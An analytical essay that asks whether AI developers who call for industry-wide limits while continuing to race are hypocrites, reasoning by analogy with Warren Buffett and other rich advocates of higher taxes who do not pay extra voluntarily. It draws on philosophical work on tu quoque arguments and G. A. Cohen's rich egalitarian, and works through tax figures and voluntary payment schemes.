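# Rich advocates of higher taxes who pay no extra voluntarily, as an analogy for AI developers who call for binding limits while racing

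## The accusation made against both groups

Some rich people campaign for higher taxes on the rich. The best known is the American investor Warren Buffett, who made the case in a 2011 newspaper article. Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of them now ask for similar rules in their own field, which would hold back every frontier developer, including themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, argued that AI capabilities are growing too fast for safety work to keep up and that the companies need to slow down together. The heads of its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express.

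Critics give both groups the same reply. A billionaire who thinks he pays too little tax can send the Treasury a cheque today. A company that thinks AI is moving too fast can slow down today. Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, wrote in September 2026 that the companies "already control their own research schedules and release calendars". None of those backing Amodei's plan, he added, had publicly named a forthcoming model that it would delay. The philosopher G. A. Cohen turned the older accusation into a title: *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*

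Stripped of its subject, the accusation runs like this:

1. X says that everyone in some group, X included, should bear a cost C.
2. X could bear C today.
3. X does not bear C today.
4. So X is insincere, or at least inconsistent.

For the billionaire, C is the extra tax, and for the developer, it is whatever revenue and technical lead the company would lose by going slower.

Premise 3 is weaker when applied to the developers than the slogan suggests. TechRadar acknowledged that Anthropic had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it. A critic can fairly reply that a few weeks is a small fraction of C, but then the critic needs to give a figure for C, and so do the companies. Part of Schwartz's complaint was that nobody had said whether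 slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations of models.

A bigger difficulty is that premise 1 is about everybody bearing the burden, while premise 3 is about X bearing it alone. In *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, the philosopher Scott Aikin (2008) explained when a charge of this kind is justified (*tu quoque* is Latin for "you too"). The failure has to be a habit, since one lapse shows only a weak will. It also has to happen close in time to the advice and in circumstances like those the advice was meant for. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 but stays up himself isn't applying a double standard, because adults need less sleep.

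Aikin illustrates the collective case with a train robbery. The passengers will overpower the robber if they all rush him, but he will shoot anyone who rushes him alone. A passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays seated while the others do the same is not a hypocrite. An accuser who calls him one must also assume that anyone who thinks everyone should do something together must think he should do it alone. Most of the argument about rich tax campaigners is about that assumption, whether or not the people arguing say so.

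### What the critics ask for, and what the accused say they want

Both groups ask for a collective rule, meaning one that binds everyone it covers, such as a tax or a legal limit on AI training. Their critics ask them to act before the rule exists, though how much they ask for varies. A unilateral step means accepting part of the burden of a proposed rule before anyone is required to, as a billionaire would by sending the government a cheque or a developer would by delaying one model. A unilateral stop means ceasing the activity altogether while others remain free to continue, as a developer would if it gave up training frontier models. "Slow down, then" can mean either, and a good excuse for not stopping may not justify refusing to take a step.

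Amodei distinguishes between what Anthropic can do alone and what depends on others. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, not halting training. His plan has three parts. Anthropic commits on its own to the first, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access to the company much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, partly with government help. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian states.

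A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Sound public finances and a lower chance of an AI catastrophe are both public goods. A reader commenting on a 2012 blog post about hypocrisy gave a more everyday example. Most dog owners agree that owners should clean up after their dogs, but many don't. The job is unpleasant, and one owner's effort makes no visible difference to the street.

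Two kinds of people hold back in such a situation. The free rider benefits from what others contribute and contributes nothing. The conditional supporter will contribute if enough others do, but not alone. The two behave identically until enough others contribute, when only the conditional supporter joins them. The developers present themselves as conditional supporters. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* gave the same charitable reading, that the companies want guardrails that would apply equally to their competitors, but called a less charitable one just as plausible.

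### Three conclusions that people draw

If the accuser can establish the missing premise, people then draw at least three different conclusions, often at once: that X does not believe what he says, that X acts wrongly, and that the proposal is bad.

The first two are easy to separate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei means what he writes but accuses him of misplaced priorities. Karpf says the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly and insisted that people at the company earnestly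 believe AI could kill everyone. If he is right about that belief, Coxon's charge becomes more serious.

Conversely, a billionaire might back a tax for applause while privately thinking it pointless. He misleads his audience, but if nobody owes the Treasury more than the law requires, he does no further wrong by keeping the money.

Lobbying against a binding rule is better evidence of insincerity than failing to stop voluntarily. Someone who supports limits only if they bind everyone has a reason not to go first, but that reason doesn't explain fighting the rule. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

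The third conclusion, that the proposal is bad, does not follow from either of the others. A father who smokes and tells his son not to is still right about smoking. One commenter on that same 2012 post said that whether Buffett sends in his money or keeps it doesn't change whether a tax proposal is good. Karpf's case against the evaluators is an example of an argument about the proposal itself. He says bank supervisors work because government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators at a desk in Anthropic, paid a fraction of what the staff around them earn, would end up applying for jobs there. Amodei's share sale has no bearing on whether that objection is sound.

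The economist Bryan Caplan has made the best attempt to get from the first conclusion to the third. In the 2012 Econlib post that drew those comments, he argues that sincere moral beliefs have some effect on conduct, and that people, though selfish, rarely see themselves as villains. A huge gap between what a group preaches and what it does therefore suggests that its members have little confidence in the doctrine. People are also biased towards their own side's views, so if even a doctrine's supporters cannot talk themselves into believing it, it is probably false. Caplan claims only that this should "tilt your probabilities".

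The accusation has some merit as a claim about probabilities, but it fits the tax case badly. His example is people who say that we are morally obliged to give away our surplus wealth and who then give 3% of it. Those people believe that each of them should act now. Tax campaigners believe that the law should require a whole class of people to pay more, and their failure to pay extra alone is no sign that they doubt this. His readers also pointed out that people can fail to act on a sincere belief through weakness of will.

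Aikin finds two other ways hypocrisy can count indirectly against a proposal. One concerns the speaker's authority. If we accept a claim on someone's word, signs that he does not believe it are a reason to stop accepting it. Even where he gives arguments, we may suspect that he chose his evidence selectively. This concern applies more to AI than to tax. Anyone can look up the tax rates, but outsiders rely heavily on developers for information about unreleased models, so an insincere warning would do them more harm.

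The other argument is that if people with every means of following their own advice never do, perhaps nobody can. Aikin notes that this argument can backfire on the accuser. Critics jeered at Al Gore for flying around the world to warn about carbon emissions, but if even he had no workable alternative to flying, that was evidence for his complaint that governments and industry had done too little. An AI developer might make the same argument about the race it is in, but it would first have to show that it cannot slow down, not just that slowing down is expensive.

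### How a verdict travels from one case to the other

Comparing tax campaigners to AI developers is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. A source case resembles a target case in known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. Here the source is the tax campaigner, the target is the developer, and the further feature is a verdict, such as that someone may support a rule and decline to follow it alone.

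A resemblance supports the argument only if it is relevant to the feature being carried over from one case to the other, so counting resemblances will not settle whether the argument is good. Sameness of colour among swans has the same formal properties as equality of length among lines, but the fact that swans flock is no reason to conclude that equal lines gather in groups. The philosopher Mary Hesse added what she called a no-essential-difference condition, under which an analogy fails once we know that the target lacks the properties that matter in the source.

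In negligence law, a verdict extends to a new case only when the reasons for it also apply there. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen harm from carelessness, and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse, although lifts and bottles have little in common. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

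Each defence of the billionaire has to be tested separately for AI developers, because a developer could be excused by one and not the other. If he is excused because his cheque would make no noticeable difference to the federal budget, we need to ask whether a frontier developer's restraint would also make no noticeable difference, given that only a handful of companies lead the field. If he is excused because keeping his money creates no new danger to anyone, we need to ask whether the same is true of training the next model.

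### The comparison in so many words

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about the dangers of AI, has already drawn the comparison explicitly. The comment is under *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024). Critch complained that people attack AI labs for hypocrisy without asking which kind of hypocrisy it is.

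Critch imagines several labs, all of which say or imply that nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) without adequate regulation. The first lab therefore does not build it and is not hypocritical. The second builds it, makes money, says openly that this should not be allowed, and campaigns for rules. Critch calls this "reformative hypocrisy" and thinks it can do the world more good than abstaining, because the lab uses resources from the harmful activity to oppose it. A third lab builds AGI and calls regulation hopeless, which weakens the norm. The worst labs are dishonest. Some build AGI in secret, and others call for regulation while covertly undermining it. Bores accuses the industry of roughly this last behavior, and Critch warns that labs doing it can pass for reformative hypocrites for a long time.

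The commenter agreed with Critch's overall message but denied that any of these positions is hypocrisy. Someone who advocates higher taxes without donating to the government is not a hypocrite, the commenter argued, so neither is a lab that builds while asking for rules. The commenter also rejected the missing premise, arguing that "this should not be allowed without regulation" does not entail "so I will not do it", and that Critch's first lab, which abstains, is therefore reasoning badly.

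Critch had already written in the post that reformative hypocrisy arguably should not be called hypocrisy at all. Another reader disliked his ranking and thought sanctimony was worse than plain deception, but regretted that one word covers both people who try to improve an imperfect world while living in it and people who condemn others for what they do themselves. A third asked whether competing in a rat race while campaigning to abolish it would count. These remarks are more about the word "hypocrisy" than the tax example.

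The tax example needs more defence than the comment gives it. Critch's reformative lab says that building AGI without adequate regulation should not be allowed *at all*, whereas few tax campaigners think it should be forbidden to be rich. People also disagree about how to judge the tax campaigner. Under Caplan's post, one reader argued that if Buffett thinks it unfair to pay a lower rate than his secretary, he can fix that tomorrow by donating. Another replied that the unfairness Buffett has in mind concerns everyone above a certain income, so his donation would not remove it. Until someone settles which of them is right, and why, there is no agreed judgment of tax campaigners to apply to AI developers.

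## Warren Buffett and the demand that he write a cheque

The two readers who disagreed under Caplan's post were arguing about a short article in The New York Times from August 2011. Buffett (2011), in *Stop coddling the super-rich*, reported that he had paid $6,938,744 in federal income and payroll taxes for the previous year, or 17.4% of his taxable income. The other twenty people in his office had paid between 33% and 41% of theirs, with an average of 36%. They earned salaries, which are subject to payroll tax as well as income tax. Most of his income came from investments, which Congress taxed at 15%.

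Buffett proposed leaving rates alone for 99.7% of taxpayers. Households making more than $1 million would pay a higher rate on taxable income above that amount, including dividends and capital gains. There were 236,883 such households in 2009. The 8,274 households making $10 million or more would face a further increase. He didn't say what the new rates should be. Twelve members of Congress were about to look for $1.5 trillion in deficit reduction. *Republicans reject Buffett’s tax argument*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he told an interviewer he would choose those twelve if he could pick twelve readers.

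Critics replied quickly, mostly to say that Buffett should pay more voluntarily. Senator John Cornyn of Texas said he was sure that the Treasury "would take a voluntary payment for deficit reduction". A spokesman for Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, asked why Buffett didn't "just do it". Michele Bachmann, a Minnesota congresswoman, told him to "write a big check today" and suggested that he hand over everything he had above $200,000, in remarks reprinted in The New Republic's *Zinging Warren Buffett*. The commentator Pat Buchanan put the figure at $5 billion, according to a headline in TaxProf Blog's list of reactions.

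The Wall Street Journal's *Warren Buffett's Tax Dodge* (2011) closed with the same suggestion, but most of the editorial made objections that don't depend on whether Buffett sends a cheque. It argued that companies had already paid up to 35% on the profits behind his dividends and capital gains, bringing the combined rate close to 45%, and that roughly 90% of the people who would pay more under President Obama's plan were not millionaires, because it started at $200,000. The Patriot Post's *Buffett’s Claim of Coddling Is Super-Rich* (2011), a reposted Boston Globe column, added another such objection. It cited official estimates that the average federal tax rate was 29.5% for the top 1% of households and 14.3% for the middle fifth, which, if right, would make Buffett's office unrepresentative.

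### A gift and a rule

*Voluntary Taxes?*, a column on the legal commentary site Verdict, gave the fullest defence of Buffett about two weeks after his article appeared. It argued that he had called for the government to collect more money from the rich, rather than saying that he felt a personal need to pay more. A gift from one rich person leaves the other 236,882 households paying the same tax as before. The government also cannot plan around such gifts, because rebuilding infrastructure or improving schools takes decades and requires income that doesn't depend on donors' moods. The column also argued that someone who honestly pays what the law requires has done his part, and that anything further is admirable but optional.

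Verdict also complained that the critics had left nobody entitled to propose a tax on the rich, because they dismissed poor advocates as envious and rich ones as hypocrites. The complaint is fair, but it shows only that the critics argue unfairly, and a rich advocate might still be a hypocrite.

The column overreaches when it says the critics' logic would make all taxation voluntary. Cornyn was asking for a top-up, which leaves compulsory taxes in place. A reader in the comments raised a better objection to the defence of Buffett: by its reasoning, a man who favours strict drink-driving laws may drive drunk himself. The defence can avoid that conclusion, but only if paying extra tax differs from driving sober in two ways. One more sober driver makes the road safer whatever other drivers do, and people have a duty not to endanger each other even where no law requires it. Buffett's defenders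 need it to be true that one person's extra payment achieves very little unless others pay too, and that nobody owes it until the law requires it.

Bloomberg View's *Bachmann shifts into overdrive, but attack on Buffett a clunker* (2011) made the first of these claims outright. It argued that if Buffett gave every penny he had, the sum would be "too small to make much difference", but that everyone in his position acting together could make a significant difference. It therefore presented him as a conditional supporter who can reasonably tell his peers "I will if you will". The editors admitted that they had not spoken with Buffett and were attributing their own view to him.

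### How big a cheque?

Buffett's fortune was small compared with the federal deficit. His Berkshire Hathaway shares were worth about $38 billion in July 2011, according to an estimate quoted in Future of Capitalism's *Buffett and Taxes* (2011). A Senate Republican memo, Ferrier and Lawless's *Hatch Memo on JCT “Buffett Rule” Legislation Analysis* (2012), cited a deficit of over $1 trillion for the fourth year running. If he could have sold all his shares at that price, the one-time payment would have covered less than 4% of one year's deficit, or about two weeks of borrowing.

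But the tax named after him was also small. The "Buffett rule" was Obama's principle that millionaires should not pay a smaller share of their income in tax than people who earn less. In 2012, Senate Democrats turned it into a bill that set a minimum rate of 30% for people making more than $1 million a year. The bill differed slightly from Buffett's article, which had proposed higher rates rather than a minimum. According to CNNMoney's *Buffett Rule would raise less than $5 billion in taxes a year* (2012), Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the bill to raise $47 billion over ten years, or $4.7 billion a year.

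If the $6.94 million Buffett paid in tax was 17.4% of his taxable income, that income was about $39.9 million. Under the bill, a flat 30% would have come to roughly $12 million, so he would have owed about $5 million more. That $5 million is a rough figure for his fair share, meaning what he would have to give if everyone who should contribute did so. The table compares it with two of the larger sums in the argument.

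| The cheque | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion deficit | Equivalent revenue from the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffett's extra tax at a 30% rate | about $5 million | 0.0005% | about nine hours |
| Buchanan's challenge | $5 billion | 0.5% | just over a year |
| All his Berkshire shares | about $38 billion | 3.8% | about eight years |

Buchanan was asking Buffett alone for slightly more than the bill would have raised in a year from every millionaire in the country. The last row is awkward for Buffett's side, because if $38 billion is too little to matter, it is hard to see why $47 billion over a decade matters. It is also awkward for the Republicans, because Ferrier and Lawless called the bill's revenue "meager" while members of the same party were telling Buffett to contribute personally to deficit reduction.

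The $47 billion figure is part of the trouble. Roberton Williams explained in *Buffett Rule Revenue* that the committee had assumed that tax cuts passed since 2001 would expire on schedule. Many millionaires would then already be paying 30%, so the minimum would not affect them. If Congress extended the cuts, as most opponents of the bill wanted, the same bill would raise $162 billion. Buffett's fortune would then equal a little over two years of the bill's revenue. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *A “Small Improvement” Worth Making* noted that even $47 billion was close to a decade of spending on the National Cancer Institute. The bill won 51 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

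Critics also understated what heavier taxes on the very rich could raise. Conrad Black, quoted in The Week's *Should the super-rich pay more?*, claimed that taxing Buffett's rich friends at 50% would cut the deficit by at most a third of one percent. According to Buffett's article, the 400 highest earners made a total of $90.9 billion in 2008 and paid 21.5% of it in tax. Raising that rate to 50% would bring in about $26 billion more a year if nobody changed their behaviour, or about 2.6% of a trillion-dollar deficit. Black expected a good deal of avoidance, but it would have to eliminate most of that extra revenue for his figure to be right.

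The bottom of the range matters more for the charge of hypocrisy, since the bill would have taken about $5 million a year from Buffett, not his fortune. The federal government was then borrowing that much every two and a half minutes, which is a good reason to say that the cheque would achieve nothing visible. But $5 million was also only about one part in 7,600 of his shareholding, so he can hardly use the cost as an excuse.

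People disagreed about whether the Buffett Rule would affect Buffett. Outside the Beltway's *Warren Buffett's Taxes Probably Won't Increase Under The "Buffett Rule"* relayed the view of James Freeman, a Wall Street Journal writer, that it would have little impact, but Financial Advisor's *Top Earners Pay Higher Tax Rate Without Buffett Rule* quoted a prediction that high earners like him would be "clobbered". On his 2010 figures, the rule would have raised his tax bill by about 70% without noticeably changing his wealth.

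### Where people may pay extra

The U.S. Treasury accepts voluntary payments. Its *Gifts to the United States Government* describes an account, open since 1843, for people "wishing to express their patriotism to the United States". The government can spend that money on anything. A separate programme, started in the 1960s, takes gifts to reduce the public debt. Newspapers often treat the two as one, and the figures they print are usually for the debt programme.

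Voluntary gifts to reduce the federal debt are tiny. Donors gave $67.3 million over 29 years, an average of $2.3 million a year, according to Fox Business' *Want to help with America's $36 trillion debt?*. Teche Today's *Covering Uncle Sam’s Debt* (2025) put the peak at just over $3 million in 2012 and the total for 2022 at $180,300. The Treasury has since begun to accept payment through Venmo and PayPal, and a post about this drew millions of views in July 2025. Even so, the monthly totals that Young and the Invested (2026) listed for November 2025 to June 2026 add up to about $501,000. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Receipts by Source* gives federal receipts of $5,234.6 billion for fiscal 2025, so the government took in about as much every three seconds as it received in gifts over those eight months. A cheque from Buffett for his extra $5 million would have more than doubled the gifts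 received in any year cited here.

Massachusetts makes giving easier still. Since 2002 its income tax form has had a box that lets people pay 5.85% instead of the standard rate, which was 5.1% in 2017. New England Public Media's *Voluntarily Pay More Taxes?* reported that an average of 1,200 people a year had ticked it, adding just over a quarter of a million dollars to a state budget of about $40 billion. An accountant in Lenox said no client had ever asked him about it. The Pioneer Institute's *When Is a Tax Not a Tax?* found that 2,727 people ticked the box in 2009 and 1,737, about one filer in two thousand, did so in 2011. Many of them ended up owing no state income tax at all. The average extra payment works out at around $210, which is what someone with an income of about $30,000 would add, so few of the people ticking the box can have been rich.

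After the opposition attacked it for cutting taxes while drawing on the country's oil wealth, Norway's government opened a voluntary tax scheme in June 2017. Blacktower's *Norway Wealth Management Tax Scheme a Dud* quotes Siv Jensen, the finance minister, as saying that people who felt undertaxed "now have the opportunity to pay more". This was the same retort made in America, but here the government had set up a payment system to go with it. Soon after the launch the scheme had collected $1,325, according to Austaxpolicy. Blacktower, a financial adviser's blog and not the best of sources, added that Jonas Gahr Støre, the wealthy Labour leader who had called taxes on the rich unfairly low, had not paid in. Norway's top income tax rate was already 46.7%, so its citizens had less reason than most to think they were undertaxed.

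Low take-up is good evidence for Verdict's claim that no government could fund itself through gifts, and that very few supporters of higher taxes think paying extra alone is worth the money. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are sincere, because free riders and conditional supporters would both leave the box blank. Economists can tell the two groups apart in laboratory experiments on public goods, but not from tax forms. Some people also have other reasons for not paying extra. One Massachusetts resident told New England Public Media that they would want to know where the money was going.

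A compulsory tax raised far more. In November 2022 Massachusetts voters approved a 4% surtax on income over $1 million, and the Massachusetts Department of Revenue's *Report on the Determination of Whether Net State Tax Revenues Exceeded Allowable* estimated that it yielded $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024, nearly nine thousand times what the optional rate used to raise. Most of the people who voted for the surtax will never pay it, so the majority's support doesn't show how many millionaires were willing to pay more on condition that others did too.

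### Why his money goes elsewhere

None of this quite describes Buffett, because he gives money away without waiting for others to do the same. By 2011 he had pledged 99% of his fortune to charity. Conditional support can explain why someone keeps his money, but Buffett has chosen to give his to charity rather than to the Treasury.

The Boston Globe column in The Patriot Post was the clearest on this point. It conceded, as most critics would not, that "merely favoring a change in the law" doesn't oblige anyone to behave as if the law had already changed. It then accused Buffett of presenting the tax as his own moral obligation, since he wrote that *he* had been spared and coddled, and of sending his money to charity because he thinks it will do more good there.

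The accusation about his wording is the weaker one, because "They spared me" is a complaint about the people who write the tax code. It does raise an issue of fairness that a gift could partly address, since about $7.4 million would have brought Buffett's payment up to the 36% that his office colleagues paid. Both of Caplan's readers therefore had a point, because the cheque would have ended the unfairness inside Buffett's office but nowhere else.

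The charge about charity is harder to answer, because Buffett has confirmed it more than once. In 2007 a CNBC interviewer asked why he didn't leave his fortune to the government. He replied, as quoted in The Wall Street Journal, that he would choose the government over making "some young Buffett a multibillionaire". But he said the Gates Foundation and his children's foundations would do a better job than either, with lower costs and a better choice of beneficiaries. The economist David Henderson concluded on Econlib (2011) that people who could send an extra cheque to the tax office but give to charity instead have shown which they value more.

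The issue came back in 2021, when the news organisation ProPublica obtained confidential tax records of the richest Americans. Its *The Secret IRS Files* reported that Buffett had paid $23.7 million in taxes from 2014 to 2018, while his wealth grew by $24.3 billion. ProPublica called this a "true tax rate" of 0.1%. InvestmentNews' *Beware the sleight of hand in ProPublica's pitch to tax the wealthy* objected that he had paid about 19% of his reported income of $125 million. If the 30% minimum had been law, he would have paid about $14 million more over the five years, which is still tiny compared with the growth in his wealth.

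Buffett replied in a statement, printed in part by the Sun Journal, that he believed his money would be "of more use to society if disbursed philanthropically" than if the government used it to "slightly reduce an ever-increasing U.S. debt". *Warren Buffett, Who Advocates Higher Taxes, Defends Paying the Least*, an unsigned copy of a news report, quotes the statement as continuing "that will be for Congress to decide".

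Can someone believe this and still argue for higher taxes on the rich? Buffett's 2007 answer suggests how. Suppose that a dollar does an amount of good *g* in a well-run foundation, *t* in the Treasury and *c* in the hands of an heir. His ranking is *g* > *t* > *c*. Now let *s* be the share of a tax's revenue that would otherwise have gone to good foundations, and assume that the rest would have gone to heirs. Each dollar collected does *t* of good and gives up *sg* + (1 − *s*)*c*. The tax is therefore worth having when

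*s* < (*t* − *c*) / (*g* − *c*).

With invented values of 3, 2 and 1 for *g*, *t* and *c*, the tax does more good than harm as long as less than half the money would otherwise have gone to charity. That may well be true of the very rich as a class, but it is clearly not true of Buffett, who has promised nearly everything to charity. So he can consistently want the tax for his class and think that the Treasury is the wrong place for his own money.

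On these assumptions, however, taxing the money that Buffett plans to give away would make the world slightly worse, so the case for taxing him has to rest on fairness. His charity is most awkward on that ground, because a nurse who trusts the local food bank more than the federal government still has to pay her taxes first, while Buffett can shield far more of his wealth from tax. Future of Capitalism pointed out that a donor of shares that have risen in value avoids capital gains tax on the rise. The Wall Street Journal remarked that nobody had heard him call for an end to the deduction for charitable giving.

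He might answer that one person's money can only trim the debt, while a tax on the whole class could pay for things that foundations can't. But his fortune was worth about eight years of the Buffett rule's revenue on the official estimate, so this answer is weaker for him than for almost anyone else in the country. His better answer is the remark about Congress, in which he says what he would do with the money if the choice is his and accepts that Congress may take the choice away. Fortune (2024) reported that he said much the same about Berkshire's taxes at its 2024 shareholder meeting, where he expected that Congress might one day take a larger share of its earnings "and we'll pay it". That position is respectable, but it is different from being willing to pay more if others do too. The best evidence that he also holds this conditional view is his offer to match gifts to the Treasury by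 members of Congress.

### The campaign in 2026

Critics are still scrutinizing Buffett's numbers. RealClearMarkets' *Warren Buffett's Latest Progressive Tax Rate Whopper* (2026) criticized a 2015 speech in which he said the tax rate of the top 400 earners had fallen from 26.4% in 1992 to 16.7% in 2012. His 2011 article had put the 1992 rate at 29.2%. The two 1992 figures are compatible, since the article divided the tax by taxable income and the speech seems to have divided it by a larger measure of income, but people who distrust him understandably find such differences suspicious.

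Patriotic Millionaires, an American group, also campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. The usual defence of Buffett applies to its members too, since their voluntary payments still wouldn't tax anyone unwilling to pay. But unlike a single billionaire, the members could agree that each will pay his or her fair share if the others do, and then none could refuse on the grounds of having to pay alone. They could still say that the total would be too small to matter, or that the people who most need taxing would stay out.

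Massachusetts gives some idea of what happens when campaigners for such taxes win. The surtax had raised more than $6 billion by March 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Massachusetts Lost $4B of Income After Millionaire Tax* (2026), and several other Democratic-run states have approved or are considering similar taxes. The loss in that headline is the net $4.2 billion of annual income that left with people who moved away in 2023, the surtax's first year. Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Loses Billions in Income After Millionaire Tax* (2026) added that this was 8% more than in 2022, so about $3.9 billion had left the year before anyone owed the surtax. The surtax therefore can't explain most of the outflow, although the wealthy did make up a larger share of those leaving. California has been debating a wealth tax on billionaires, and The Week reported that the technology investors Peter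 Thiel and Larry Page were preparing to move their residency out of the state.

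## Cohen's case against the rich egalitarian

Buffett's best reason for not sending the cheque was that he wanted a whole class of people to pay more, and a gift from him would not make anyone else pay. Cohen (2000), in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich*, criticizes someone who cannot use that reason so easily. The rich egalitarian is a wealthy person who believes that justice requires far more equality, lives under a government that will not bring it about in the foreseeable future, and keeps her money. Her belief is about how people should fare, so if she thinks it unjust that a family across town lives in misery while she lives in comfort, she can make that family better off tomorrow, whatever other rich people do.

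Cohen taught political philosophy at Oxford and grew up in a communist family in Montreal. He treated the question at greater length in the last chapter of a book with the same title, reproduced in Gifford Lectures' *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, and drew much of it from life. A rich communist he calls David B. once told him, in an office building that David B. owned, how wonderful it was to see Soviet factories running without a capitalist in sight. In the 1970s a caller to a phone-in programme asked Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, why he didn't pay off his party's debts, since he would still have plenty left. Lever gave no answer, and the host didn't seem to think he owed one. Cohen applies the same criticism to himself, because he earned far more than the average person and gave away only a small fraction of his income.

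Cohen objects to what people keep, since someone who earns a great deal could use the money to promote equality. Her fair share to contribute is whatever she has beyond what an equal society would leave her, as Buffett's was the $5 million. Macleod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, sets out two further conditions for the objection to apply to her. We must be able to estimate the excess at least roughly, and she must be able to do some good with it, either for people whom the present distribution wrongs or for the egalitarian cause.

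### Three questions about the same conduct

Cohen uses his title question to ask only whether the rich egalitarian can reconcile her conduct with her belief in equality. Others might use it to ask whether she really holds that belief or whether she acts wrongly.

Cohen takes the sincerity of rich egalitarians for granted: "I know they believe in it." Philosophers have disputed since Socrates whether people can deliberately do what they think is wrong. In the early 1960s the philosopher Alan Montefiore asked many people, who split about evenly, and each side found its answer obvious. Cohen thinks people can easily do what they think is wrong. R. M. Hare, who disagreed, asked what more could show that a person doesn't believe she ought to do something than that she can do it and doesn't intend to. Cohen replies that she can show her belief in other ways, for instance by sincerely criticising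 other people or regretting her own conduct, especially if she loses something by saying so.

In *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, Pleasants (2023) thought that Cohen set the question of sincerity aside too quickly. We wouldn't call someone who regularly eats meat a vegetarian, however sincere he seemed, so we need to explain why we let a rich person call herself an egalitarian. One explanation is that "vegetarian" describes what a person eats, while "egalitarian" mostly describes what they think and vote for.

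A rich egalitarian could defend her sincerity by saying that she is no saint, that luck gave her more choices than most people have, and that she handles them about as decently as anyone else would. Cohen accepts this as a defence of her sincerity, but it concedes that she falls short of her principles. The rich communists he knew conceded nothing of the kind. They held three things together:

1. They believed in equality.
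2. They were rich, and gave away little of what they had.
3. They thought that in keeping the rest they were being true to their principles.

An excuse cannot reconcile these statements. In Cohen's usage, a person with an excuse should still have acted differently but deserves less blame, while a person with a justification did not need to act differently. People usually call the rich egalitarian's defences excuses, but she needs them to be justifications.

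### Egalitarians who do not appeal to justice

The shortest defence of a rich egalitarian is that preferring an equal society does not commit her to any particular behaviour in an unequal one. Cohen grants that her position is logically consistent but argues that this does little to justify it. If everyone in her society lived by an egalitarian norm except her and one stubborn rich man, the same defence would let her keep her money, because the society would still be unequal if she gave it up. Cohen says that what matters is why she favours equality. If her reason is that inequality is unjust, she has to explain why she is content to hold money that she regards as part of the injustice.

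She might instead hate the division between rich and poor because it destroys community, and doubt that her giving would mend it. In a society of twenty million rich people and eighty million poor ones, she could give until she and the people she helped were only slightly better off than the poor are now. That would not clearly make the society less divided, and by some measures it might make it more so. Cohen asks why this division is hateful and the one between redheads and brunettes is not. Part of his answer is that the poor have good reason to feel wronged by it. He admits that her position is consistent if she sincerely denies this, so the excuse can work, but only for someone prepared to tell the poor that their resentment is misplaced.

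Another egalitarian wants as many people as possible to have what they need for a good life, and says that private action cannot ensure it. Cohen asks why she doesn't give money to people who fall just short. She can reply that she has no way of finding them, and might end up without enough herself while bringing nobody else up to that level. Cohen thinks this may excuse a professor on a good salary, but it doesn't excuse the very rich, who could pay for an operation that would almost certainly turn a miserable life into a good one, do the same for several other people, and still live well.

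Her better reply is that thinking something good doesn't oblige her to bring it about. A person may believe that London would look better with more neo-Gothic buildings without having a duty to contribute to a campaign for them. Only act consequentialists, who hold that we must always do whatever has the best results, would disagree, and few philosophers are act consequentialists. Cohen therefore excuses everyone who finds equality desirable but doesn't think justice demands it. Those who do think so are harder to excuse, because they benefit from what they call an injustice and could pass the benefit to people who suffer from it.

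### A drop in the ocean

A rich egalitarian may say that even if she gave until she had only an average standard of living, it would make a negligible difference. To see how far she is right, suppose that in the society of twenty million rich people and eighty million poor ones, the rich have $100,000 a year each and the poor $15,000. An equal division would give everyone $32,000. Her fair share of the giving is therefore $68,000, exactly enough to bring four poor people up to $32,000.

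Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one person has everything. With two groups, it equals the rich group's share of income minus its share of the population, here 62.5% minus 20%, or 0.425.

| | Nobody gives | She alone gives | All the rich give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Her income | $100,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
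| Income of each of the four people | $15,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |

When she gives alone, the coefficient stays the same to fourteen decimal places. Her gift moves her closer to the poor but further from the rest of the rich, and it moves the four people she helps closer to the rich but further from the rest of the poor. These effects cancel almost exactly. Yet the four people's incomes more than double, and they gain as much as they would if every rich person gave.

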